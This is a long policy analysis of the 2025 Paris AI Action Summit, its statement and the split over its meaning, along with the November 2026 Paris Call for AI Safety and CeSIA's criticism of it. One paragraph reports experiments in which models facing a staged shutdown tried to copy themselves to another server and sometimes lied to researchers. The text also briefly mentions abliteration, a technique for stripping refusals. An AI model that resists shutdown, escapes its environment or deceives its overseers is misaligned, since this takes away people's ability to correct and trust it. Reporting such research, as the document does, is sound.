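| An early announcement of the next host, perhaps Singapore | India emerged as the likely host |

The foundation is the closest match, but it's weak evidence of influence because FLI was probably supporting something the hosts already wanted. Bouverot treated the foundation as one of France's own main projects, and the committee's chair put the foundation's planned budget at €2.5 billion over five years. Opening the letter with support for it was still a sensible lobbying tactic.

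The final version, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), came out on 6 February. It repeats nearly all of the November requests and adds the two-track plan and a regular schedule for summits. By then it was far too late to add sessions. Bouverot had told deputies the day before that the organisers had chosen the round-table titles much earlier, and the European Commission had sent EU governments the final text of the declaration on 4 February. Only the new suggestions about future summits could still have been used.

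### The organisers' case

The French organisers argued that AI affected everyone and that earlier summits had involved too few people. France invited more than 100 countries, compared with 28 at Bletchley. Campos and Touzet noted that France saw the event as the AI equivalent of the UN climate conferences. Julien Nocetti, the foreign ministry adviser who spoke beside Bouverot in parliament, said in a personal capacity that the AI economy clearly favoured rich countries, while badly paid workers in poorer ones prepared the data. A summit limited to countries with advanced AI would have excluded most people with that complaint.

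Bouverot also wanted to make the subject more concrete. She expected AI to change many jobs and said that workers would need training and a say in those changes. Without training, she argued, people would be more afraid of AI and France would fall further behind. On the environment, she promised a coalition to measure data centres' energy use and encourage smaller, more efficient models. She said the summit would be the first international meeting to deal with AI and energy together.

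Groups concerned with present harms had asked for much of this since Bletchley, and some were pleased. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, the directors of AlgorithmWatch, criticized the billion-dollar promises and the technology companies' parties, but they thought the debate about making AI sustainable had entered international politics "to stay" (Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*). Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found general agreement that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, as well as worry about a push for deregulation.

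Others went further and welcomed the end of the focus on safety. eTrade for all, a development partnership, published an article calling the summit a success that had rebalanced attention among different risks. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, titled his piece *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025).

The organisers' third argument was that the extreme risks were doubtful. When asked shortly before the summit about AI escaping human control, Bouverot said, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment" after the release of ChatGPT, and that public debate had since moved on to the real effects of AI without France prompting it.

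Whether she was right depends on what counts as evidence. No AI system had escaped human control, and experts disagreed widely about whether one ever would. But in December 2024 Apollo Research published experiments in which leading models faced an invented threat of shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it when researchers asked. Artificial tests like these can't show what a model would do in ordinary use, but they are evidence that the danger was worth studying. France had acknowledged that danger at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

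Bouverot also said, reasonably, that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. Following that principle would have given the International AI Safety Report, the most thorough attempt to establish such a consensus, a central place in the summit.

The last argument was economic. Bouverot told deputies that the summit had a "clear" economic goal, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She wanted a "third way" between the American and Chinese models, with smaller, open systems for specific uses. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* likewise combines inclusive governance with the need to "preserve our sovereignty". France feared depending on foreign companies for a technology that could transform its economy, and most of the deputies who questioned Bouverot seemed to share that fear.

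Europe's need to compete explains why France wanted investors in Paris, but it is a weaker argument against international thresholds. The EU already had binding rules for the most capable models, so a shared threshold would have put some of the same pressure on American and Chinese rivals. France might still have preferred no thresholds at all. Its government and Mistral AI had both lobbied for softer rules in the AI Act, and Bouverot thought AI companies had already made "quite a lot of commitments". She wanted to make those compatible with each other before adding more.

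### Whether the thresholds had to go

The Paris summit's agenda was broad enough to include thresholds, with five themes, a working group on safety and about 100 side events. The shortage of seats that Britain cited at Bletchley was therefore not the problem. Experts spent two hours discussing thresholds on 7 February, at an official side event near Paris that the OECD organised with the British AI Safety Institute.

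The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) shows that the right people were available. Delaborde gave one of the introductions. Malcolm Murray, SaferAI's head of research, joined a panel with representatives of the EU's AI Office and an association of frontier AI companies, an aerospace engineer and a nuclear safety official. A second panel included representatives of Google DeepMind, Meta, the British institute and Humane Intelligence.

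The discussion also showed why the work was hard. According to the OECD's summary of the event, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, aviation regulators in the United States want the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that limit would allow about one such failure every 20 years. Regulators can set this limit because they have decades of data on how aircraft fail. Frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure with confidence.

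AI companies therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in tests. A company might require stronger security once its model can guide a beginner through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. A test can show whether the model has that ability, but not how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. To estimate those from a test result, experts have to model who might misuse the system and what else could stop them. The participants said that uncertainty about this step had led developers to set their thresholds in very different ways.

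Some participants pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it. There was also some agreement to build on, since developers often set thresholds for the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own. But participants warned against groupthink and wanted governments, civil society and the public to help decide how safe is safe enough, because that is partly a question of values.

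The event produced a list of open questions and an email address for people working on them. Nine months earlier, ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by then, but the organisers wrote only that the discussions had "started this urgent process". France was not solely to blame for the delay, since the other 26 countries and the EU had made the same plan and any of them could have presented a draft. The change of government in Washington also made agreement less likely, because President Trump had repealed his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January.

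The wide guest list was an obstacle only if every country had to agree. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU went ahead without China, and France could have reconvened the same group in Paris for a short session on what they had achieved. Even a progress report admitting that the science wasn't ready would have kept the plan going. This would have taken almost nothing away from the other themes, but it would have meant talking about danger in front of investors. Political priorities therefore seem a better explanation than lack of space, and scientific difficulty seems to have been a convenient excuse for everyone.

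Researchers continued the work without governments. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman 2025) offered policymakers and companies 79 pages of advice on how to set thresholds. Segerie contributed to all three rounds of drafting for the EU's code of practice and says the final draft included some of his recommendations word for word. If so, CeSIA achieved more through the EU code than at the Paris summit.

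CeSIA's demands became simpler after Paris. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Segerie announced a campaign for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with the support of more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI leaders. "If nations cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI," he said, they should at least agree on what it must never do. Red lines avoid some of the calculations that make thresholds difficult, but governments would still have to decide how to test whether a system had crossed one.

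CeSIA has also used an opinion poll against Macron's promise that France and Europe would "accelerate". CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reported that only 8% of French people wanted to speed up AI and that 75% feared losing control of some systems. Large majorities supported every regulation in the survey, including red lines and compulsory audits. Like ControlAI's polls in Britain, these results are weak evidence of how much voters care.

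At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Segerie held a workshop on red lines with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. The summit's final declaration had seven sections, which the Indian hosts called "chakras", including one on safe AI. CeSIA titled its newsletter about the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

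## The Paris statement and the split over its meaning

In their Paris statement of 11 February 2025, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but left out the dangers those summits had described. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Some safety campaigners were delighted by the refusals, although neither government had refused simply because it wanted stronger language on safety. Other commentators welcomed the omission of the dangers.

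### What the statement says

The French presidency released the official text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In it, the signatories affirmed six priorities:

1. Making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides.
2. Ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".
3. Helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration.
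4. Using AI in ways that benefit workers and sustainable growth.
5. Making AI sustainable for people and the planet.
6. Strengthening international cooperation on governance.

The signatories then listed three ways to deliver on these priorities. Nine countries, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, had founded a platform to support AI in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and wanted a network of other observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. None of the three is mainly about safety, though the platform is supposed to help with auditing, among many other things.

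The Paris statement mentions safety in four passages. Two list "safe" among several adjectives describing good AI. The third calls for a "global reflection" on safety and other subjects, such as gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. Only the fourth is specifically about safety. It says that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". The signatories then promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

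That promise contains the statement's only use of the word "risk". The somewhat longer Bletchley Declaration uses it 18 times. The table below compares the two texts.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Nothing |
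| Dangerous misuse | Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Nothing |
| False information | Frontier AI may amplify disinformation | Governments will "keep addressing" risks to information integrity |
| Developers' duties | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Notes earlier voluntary commitments |
| Governments' plans | "Risk-based policies" and tools for safety testing | "Global reflection" on many subjects, including safety |
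| Science | Support for an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Renewed commitment to start a UN scientific panel on AI |
| Next meeting | Another summit in 2024 | Other AI conferences, but no further summit in this series |

The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, but it named the dangers governments meant to work on, so campaigners could later remind them of what they had acknowledged. The Paris statement gave campaigners very little to quote. It did not withdraw anything, however, and countries that signed both are still on record as recognising the potential for catastrophic harm.

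### The leaked draft

In the week before the summit, the AI news site Transformer published a complete draft of the statement dated 30 January, giving outside groups a rare chance to comment on the wording. Most of the experts quoted in Transformer's *Leaked* were appalled. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British AI Safety Institute, thought the draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and noted that it did not mention governments testing AI systems. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI called it a "wasted opportunity". The computer scientist Stuart Russell accused its drafters of "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

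Nick Moës, the director of The Future Society, was less severe. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" that matched recommendations from the consultation his organisation had run, and he found the public-interest platform promising. But he wanted stronger international efforts against "systemic risks and group-based harms". The French government did not answer Transformer's request for comment.

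After the summit, Transformer reported that the final statement was identical to the leaked draft, which is almost right. The passages on safety did not change. One sentence about governance differs in a version dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In that version, governments say they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in both the leaked draft and the final text they "take notes" of discussions in other international forums.

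A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations met for seven months to do the mapping. Its Indian and French chairs, Singh and Verdier, described the results separately in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The organisers may have dropped the sentence because some governments would not endorse the map, but the drafts include no explanation.

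EU governments finished voting on the statement at 19:09 on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). If the version they approved already included the sentence about mapping, the organisers altered the statement after the vote. Campaigners could therefore probably still have secured small changes after the leak, but the critics did not get any of the safety language they wanted.

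In a small sign of the statement's vagueness, Italy approved it but reserved the right to decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, because "not enough details" were available.

### Who signed

The published lists of signatories differ slightly. The French presidency's list omits Cambodia and names Estonia twice, so it has 57 different states. The Prime Minister of Canada's list has 58, including Cambodia. Most other differences between published totals depend on how many organisations are included.

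Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed the Paris statement, including China. The other six were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process had refused to sign. The signatory lists are consistent with this, but a government may also be missing because it never took part in the discussion.

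The French list also includes organisations, whereas only governments and the EU had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The organisations include BEUC, which represents European consumer groups; the Partnership on AI; the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the few present-harm groups that attended Bletchley; and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. No trade union or catastrophic-risk group is on the list. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, had urged countries not to sign because it found the statement extremely vague and lacking in ambition.

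### Britain's reasons

Britain gave several reasons for refusing to sign, and they don't all suggest the same objection. On the day, a Downing Street spokesman said the statement did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". He also said it "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

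The complaint about national security sounds like a request for a tougher text, and some other evidence supports that reading. The spokesman wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset", and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. But the word "opportunity" suggests that the government also wanted a text friendlier to business. One person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", according to Unique Tokens' copy of the article, *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. It's hard to see what this person meant, because the statement doesn't restrict anybody.

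Ministers later added a little detail. In March, Feryal Clark told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) that Britain had worked hard for text that balanced opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part. She said Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effects on the workforce. Britain therefore had no objection in principle to the broader topics France had chosen. Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the original reasons in a letter to a fellow peer that July. Neither minister identified a sentence that Britain wanted to add or remove.

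A footnote to the statement makes the argument about national security harder to assess. It limits the text to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so military systems were outside its scope. But criminals and terrorists can misuse civil AI. Governments had addressed that danger at Bletchley without discussing military uses, and Britain could have asked them to address it again in Paris. The public record does not show whether it did.

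Many people suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributes the refusal partly to "a strategic alignment with the US". Downing Street denied this, saying, "This isn't about the US." Both accounts could be partly true, because a government with real but minor objections finds it easier to refuse when a powerful ally is refusing too. When the draft leaked, Bradley had advised that Britain should "strongly consider" declining if the Americans didn't sign.

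The refusal was unpopular with some British campaigners. The fact-checking charity Full Fact issued a press release that day titled *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

### The American reasons

The American objections had even less to do with wanting more safety. Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. According to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), he also warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" of conversations at the conference.

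Vance's speech explains the administration's attitude better than its decision, since the statement doesn't regulate anything. Press reports give more specific explanations. According to the Financial Times, an official from a country that signed said the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Times reported they opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" in the statement's title (Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* is a copy of the article). China's signature may have been another reason. In his speech, Vance warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, apparently referring to China, according to DW.

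Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in The Times that the United States had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Critics repeated this widely, and some concluded that the Americans had cut safety out of the text and then refused to sign it. But the statement mentions the UN General Assembly twice and discusses AI's environmental and energy impact, so if the United States made these demands, it didn't get two of the three.

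The final statement omitted existential risk, as the Americans wanted, but France may not have needed persuading. The draft of 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office, already contained nothing on catastrophic dangers. Bouverot had also dismissed fears of AI escaping human control. American pressure may have kept such language out, but it is doubtful that any draft included it.

### Campaigners who welcomed the refusals

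Some safety advocates still celebrated the US and UK refusal to sign. When the draft leaked, Daniel Eth wrote on social media that the United States should not sign if the statement really left out loss of control and the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Afterwards he wrote that he was "proud of the US & UK for not signing on". Both comments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*.

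Mowshowitz thought the statement was actively harmful, so he was glad that Britain had refused to sign it. He considered Britain's complaint about national security "the right reason to refuse", but thought the Americans had refused for the wrong reasons. Another advocate, Connor Axiotes, didn't know how happy to be about the refusals, because neither country seemed to have acted "to take a stand for AI safety".

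An advocate can consistently want a country to reject a bad text whatever the country's motives. If dozens of governments sign a statement that ignores catastrophic risk, later hosts can treat the omission as settled policy, and a refusal by two leading AI powers makes that harder. FLI's call for countries not to sign makes sense on this basis, as does Eth's original advice, which was about what the United States should do, not why.

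Eth's pride in the United States is harder to defend, because its vice president had just dismissed worries about safety in front of the other leaders. The American objection to multilateralism also threatened the treaty on dangerous AI that most catastrophic-risk groups wanted. A government that refuses to sign a vague, non-binding text because it mentions international coordination is unlikely to accept inspections of its data centres.

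Mowshowitz's position was more careful, but it depended on accepting Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the statement. Campos and Touzet of SaferAI made a similar assumption when they counted the refusal among their reasons for hope. A law would have been a good test of whether Britain's explanation was sincere. Around the time of the summit, Kyle said that Britain would force companies to provide their models for testing. In July 2025, Twycross still described legislation as an "ambition", and the government was refining its proposals.

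### "Missed opportunity"

People worried about catastrophe considered the summit a clear failure. In Transformer's post-summit article, Shakeel Hashim argued that Macron had turned a meeting about safety into a showcase for French technology companies. The heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level systems within a few years and admitting they did not know how to make them safe, yet governments spent the week on other things. The researcher Stephen Casper compared the summit to a climate conference that raises money for fossil fuels and produces an agreement without the word "climate".

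Hashim's best argument is the one PauseAI had made for holding summits, that no country can risk slowing down alone. By this reasoning, France's use of the summit to attract investors was worse than a waste of two days, because France joined the race that the summits were supposed to slow down.

Some of the criticism was overstated. Hashim wrote that Paris ignored the earlier summits' promises "entirely", although the statement acknowledges the voluntary commitments. Max Tegmark of FLI complained that it ignored a "scientific and political consensus" on smarter-than-human AI that governments had reached at Bletchley, according to Knott. The Bletchley Declaration says that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but it doesn't mention machines smarter than humans, and scientists still disagreed about them.

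Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity", and campaigners often quoted him. But he wanted the next summit to discuss democracies' lead in AI and the economic effects of AI, as well as its risks. Campaigners who want the United States and China to cooperate can't adopt all of that agenda.

### A public-interest agenda and an industry race

Groups concerned with present harms had more to like, though AlgorithmWatch and others mixed praise with criticism. Kate Crawford was glad that Bouverot opened the summit with sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure. But by the end, she thought the gap between supporters of faster AI and the "public interest camp" had never looked wider.

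Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, the directors of the AI Now Institute, attended as delegates. They wrote that the summit was meant to interrupt the hype about AI and offer a vision of technology that serves the public, but that "the false urgency of the global AI arms race" threatened to eclipse it. They argued that the terms of this race were being set "outside the Summit", in private conversations between companies and the governments courting them. If so, a few firms could still make the most important decisions, even if a summit discussed the right subjects.

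The text of the statement supports them. The third priority includes "avoiding market concentration", but the signatories didn't promise to do anything about the size of the largest AI companies. The public-interest platform might give smaller developers access to data and computing power, which is useful but doesn't limit anyone else's power. The signatories recognised a need to know more about AI's effects on jobs and supported an observatory on its energy use. Workers had asked for a say over how employers use AI, but the statement only mentions "social dialogue".

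Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, had a similar complaint. It was pleased that the statement mentioned information integrity, but warned that the statement "stops short of committing to concrete measures" (Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*).

This verdict resembles Hashim's more than either camp usually admitted. Both blamed a race between companies and countries, and both found that the statement lacked action. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose main concern is extreme risk, also noticed that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" in Paris. Present-harm groups had gained a place on the agenda but got little done on their concerns, while catastrophic risk had dropped off it.

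### MacCarthy's case for the retreat

Mark MacCarthy thought the summit's lasting achievement was the chance to "marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI". He wrote that politicians had been embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction in 2023 but afraid to dismiss them. They adopted the term "AI safety", which could cover both those fears and more ordinary dangers. MacCarthy argued that once governments stopped worrying about machines taking over, they could concentrate on the dangers AI models actually posed.

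He wanted government institutes to keep testing models for the dangers he considered real, including cyberattacks, disinformation and help for amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, so he was not arguing for deregulation. He praised the British and American institutes for examining OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. He also welcomed Britain's decision to rename its institute the AI Security Institute because he thought the new name described its work better, but he hoped it would keep working on bias.

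This position is strong because it separates the case for testing models from a dispute about extinction that may last for decades. A government doesn't need a view on superintelligence to check whether a chatbot will explain how to culture a pathogen. The change of name may also have made the institute easier to defend to politicians who associated "safety" with science fiction.

But the Paris statement reflects few of MacCarthy's priorities. It omits biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control, and it does not mention testing models. Of the three dangers he called real, it includes only disinformation. He regretted that the United States and Britain had not signed, because their signatures would have "cemented" the retreat from speculative risks, but signing would also have meant endorsing a text that left out the other two dangers.

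MacCarthy and the catastrophic-risk groups agree about much of what governments should test for, but they disagree about loss of control. He called it far-fetched, while they thought it serious enough to prepare for before there was proof.

Other writers welcomed the change of subject for different reasons. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI preferred the statement's attention to human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. eTrade for all called the turn from long-term risks to immediate ones "a leap forward", but acknowledged that France had deliberately lowered its ambitions, even choosing the word "statement" over "declaration".

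The low ambition also weakened some European officials' support for the summits. They told CSIS that the lack of results made them consider asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies, including the UN panel.

### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report was the main scientific project begun at Bletchley, and its first full edition came out just before the Paris summit. Supporters compared it to the reports of the UN's climate panel, which give governments a common account of the science before they negotiate.

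The International AI Safety Report had little connection to the negotiations in Paris. Scientists presented it there, but Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that it was discussed in "a back room", and Hashim called this a side event. Speakers at the safety institutes' workshop also complained that the main summit should have heard more about it. The Paris statement doesn't mention the report, even in the paragraph that commends the Bletchley summit.

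The scientific work was in better shape than the statement suggests. Bengio's team had finished the report on time, and researchers from rival countries were still discussing AI's risks after their leaders had mostly stopped. China announced a new AI safety body, which held its own event and invited Tegmark to argue for cooperation between China and the United States. Knott, who was there, found the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao serious about studying and reducing the hazards.

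But governments had wanted more from Bletchley than research. In the declaration, they resolved to provide "the best science available for policy making". A report can still influence officials who read it at home, and that influence can't be measured from a summit text. Bengio said the science showed that leaders needed to take the risks "much more seriously", and that the Paris summit had "missed this opportunity".

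The signatories still supported some scientific advice, and renewed their commitment to a scientific panel at the United Nations. No single host could drop that panel from the programme, which would give it a clear advantage over Bengio's report. But in February 2025 the panel was still only a plan, while the report was finished.

People who wanted to reconnect the science with politics disagreed about how. Knott thought safety reports should be a central focus of later summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed abandoning that goal and handling extreme risks in a separate process with technical and security experts. He argued that Washington would accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more easily than rules for the whole economy, and that mixing every concern into one summit would weaken the results on all of them. Axiotes suggested that the safety institutes hold their own conferences,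 so that campaigners would not have to persuade each new host to take up safety. Separate meetings would keep the subject from depending on the host's priorities, but the experts would still need leaders to act on their findings.

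## The Paris Call of November 2026 and CeSIA's criticism

On 9 November 2026, President Macron gathered governments and AI companies to discuss AI safety, which France had pushed aside at its February 2025 summit. Signatories of the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promised outside testing, incident alerts and ways to shut models down. CeSIA, one of the French groups that had campaigned over the 2025 agenda, responded that the Call is too weak. The text largely supports this criticism, because it has no deadlines, shared risk limits or penalties. Campaigners had wanted France to return to AI safety, but worries about cyberattacks and national security explain the timing better than their campaign does.

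### The meeting and the signatories

Macron held the meeting at his official residence during the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, many of them by video, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

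Macron chose the guests, as the hosts had at the summits. He invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry under the label "Global Tech Thinkers", according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The event was far smaller than the February 2025 summit, where the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs counted 500 civil-society representatives and 468 business leaders. It resembled the "core track" on advanced AI that Velasco and colleagues had proposed before that summit, except that neither the United States nor China signed the result.

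The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories. The table compares the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, with the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day.

| | Canadian list | Dutch list |
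|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Microsoft, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The Canadian page describes the text as open to new endorsements, which probably explains the three extra countries. Neither government explains why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on only one list. Britain signed this text after refusing to sign the Paris statement of February 2025.

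Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Only five of the ten companies that signed had joined the Seoul commitments, so 15 of the 20 companies that made commitments in Seoul are missing. Some signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, do not build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed and do build such models, but they compete with Google, which did not make the same commitments.

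Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and more responsibility for developers. "From all" was an overstatement, since Bessent attended but the United States did not sign. Macron's summary of the first priority is also firmer than the Call's text.

### What the signatories promised

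The signatories made three broad commitments: to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to hold everyone involved in AI responsible according to their role, and to share information about incidents. The risks they named include cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Developers' clearest promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". Earlier summit texts focus mostly on testing and release, but a model can also be dangerous while only its developer's staff are using it. The promise covers only operations within a company's control, so it excludes copies of open models that other people have downloaded. It also doesn't specify when a company must use these mechanisms, so a developer could build them, never use them, and still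 keep the promise.

The promise about outside testing is much looser. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models on its own terms could therefore comply without changing anything.

Another, stricter passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. But these are only the standards that the authorities have "established or recognized", so the commitment adds little in a country that has none.

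The signatories call rapid alert systems for incidents "essential", but they only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

The versions also differ in whether they mention verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as urgent. The Canadian version, which went online about an hour before the French one, omits the last two words. Somebody may have added them to the other versions at the last minute. Verification appears nowhere else in the text, and the signatories did not agree on who would verify anything or how.

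### CeSIA's verdict

Stanciuc reports CeSIA's judgement that the Call lacks teeth and points out that it sets no shared risk limits. Six weeks earlier, CeSIA had described what it wanted governments to do in a statement issued with The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, a group that organises meetings on AI safety around diplomatic events. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) has 22 signatory organisations, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its demands are specific enough to test CeSIA's verdict, although it was not written in response to the Call.

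| Demand of 24 September | Paris Call of 9 November | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A common, independently verified limit on AI that improves itself | Mentions risks from "growing autonomy", but no limit | Absent |
| Clear legal liability | Policy makers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify it | Weaker |
| An independent authority that can enforce safety rules, including for internal use | Compliance with standards under the oversight of national authorities | Weaker |
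| Auditors decide what to test and can publish independently | Support for outside evaluation "where appropriate"; publication of "non-sensitive findings" | Weaker |
| Swift and public reporting of serious incidents | Support for sharing "timely information" among companies and governments | Weaker |
| An international response to crises, with shutdown mechanisms | Companies build shutdown mechanisms for their own models | Weaker |
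| Negotiations on international thresholds and an authority to verify them | Nothing | Absent |

The first demand in the September statement was not met. "RSI" in the statement's title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. CeSIA and its partners argued that AI was already advancing faster than institutions could respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. Companies had warned about the danger themselves, but they "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The campaigners wanted governments to turn those limits into a common, independently checked threshold.

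On auditing, the September proposal and the Call differ mostly in how they divide power between auditors and developers. Under the September proposal, an auditor could investigate something the company would rather keep private and publish the result. Under the Call, a developer can still decide which evaluators are appropriate and how much they see. The promise to publish results in a standard format would make companies easier to compare, but the signatories did not agree on who decides which findings are "sensitive".

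The Call's lack of deadlines may matter as much as its qualifiers. It describes "tangible and immediate results" as urgent but gives no date for any of them. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but their deadline gave outsiders a date to check compliance. The Call cites those commitments as groundwork but doesn't repeat the strictest one, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model they can't make safe.

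Governments can't create a regulator or write a liability law at a single meeting, but CeSIA and its partners had also asked them to open negotiations, and a declaration is a good place to announce those.

CeSIA has generally preferred enforceable law to voluntary promises. In July 2026 it wrote to the president of the European Commission with six other European organisations, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. They asked the EU to enforce the act. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains that the act allows the EU to order corrective measures and, as a last resort, fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Call contains no comparable powers. This matters less inside the EU, where companies face these rules whether or not they signed, than in countries without such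 a law.

### The case for the Call

The Call is a clear improvement on the Paris statement of February 2025, which mentioned neither loss of control nor weapons. The Call, which France signed, names both dangers. Leading developers signed it alongside governments and promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

The signatories also addressed the misuse of open models, on which CeSIA and the French government had disagreed. Developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's built-in tendency to refuse harmful requests. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, two of the best-known supporters of open models, were among those who signed. They agreed only that the problem is important and that solutions should preserve the benefits of openness, so the statement does not restrict them. Still, acknowledging the danger was a change from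 early 2025, when the French government presented open models mainly as a way to catch up with the United States and China.

In late September, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused leading AI companies of using the safety debate to cover up their "negligence", according to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot in *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026). Six weeks later, Mistral signed a text about loss of control alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent companies in that debate. The two positions are compatible, because Mensch was criticising other companies' conduct. Mistral had long failed to publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul, but it has now promised to disclose risks and support outside tests, and campaigners can check whether it does.

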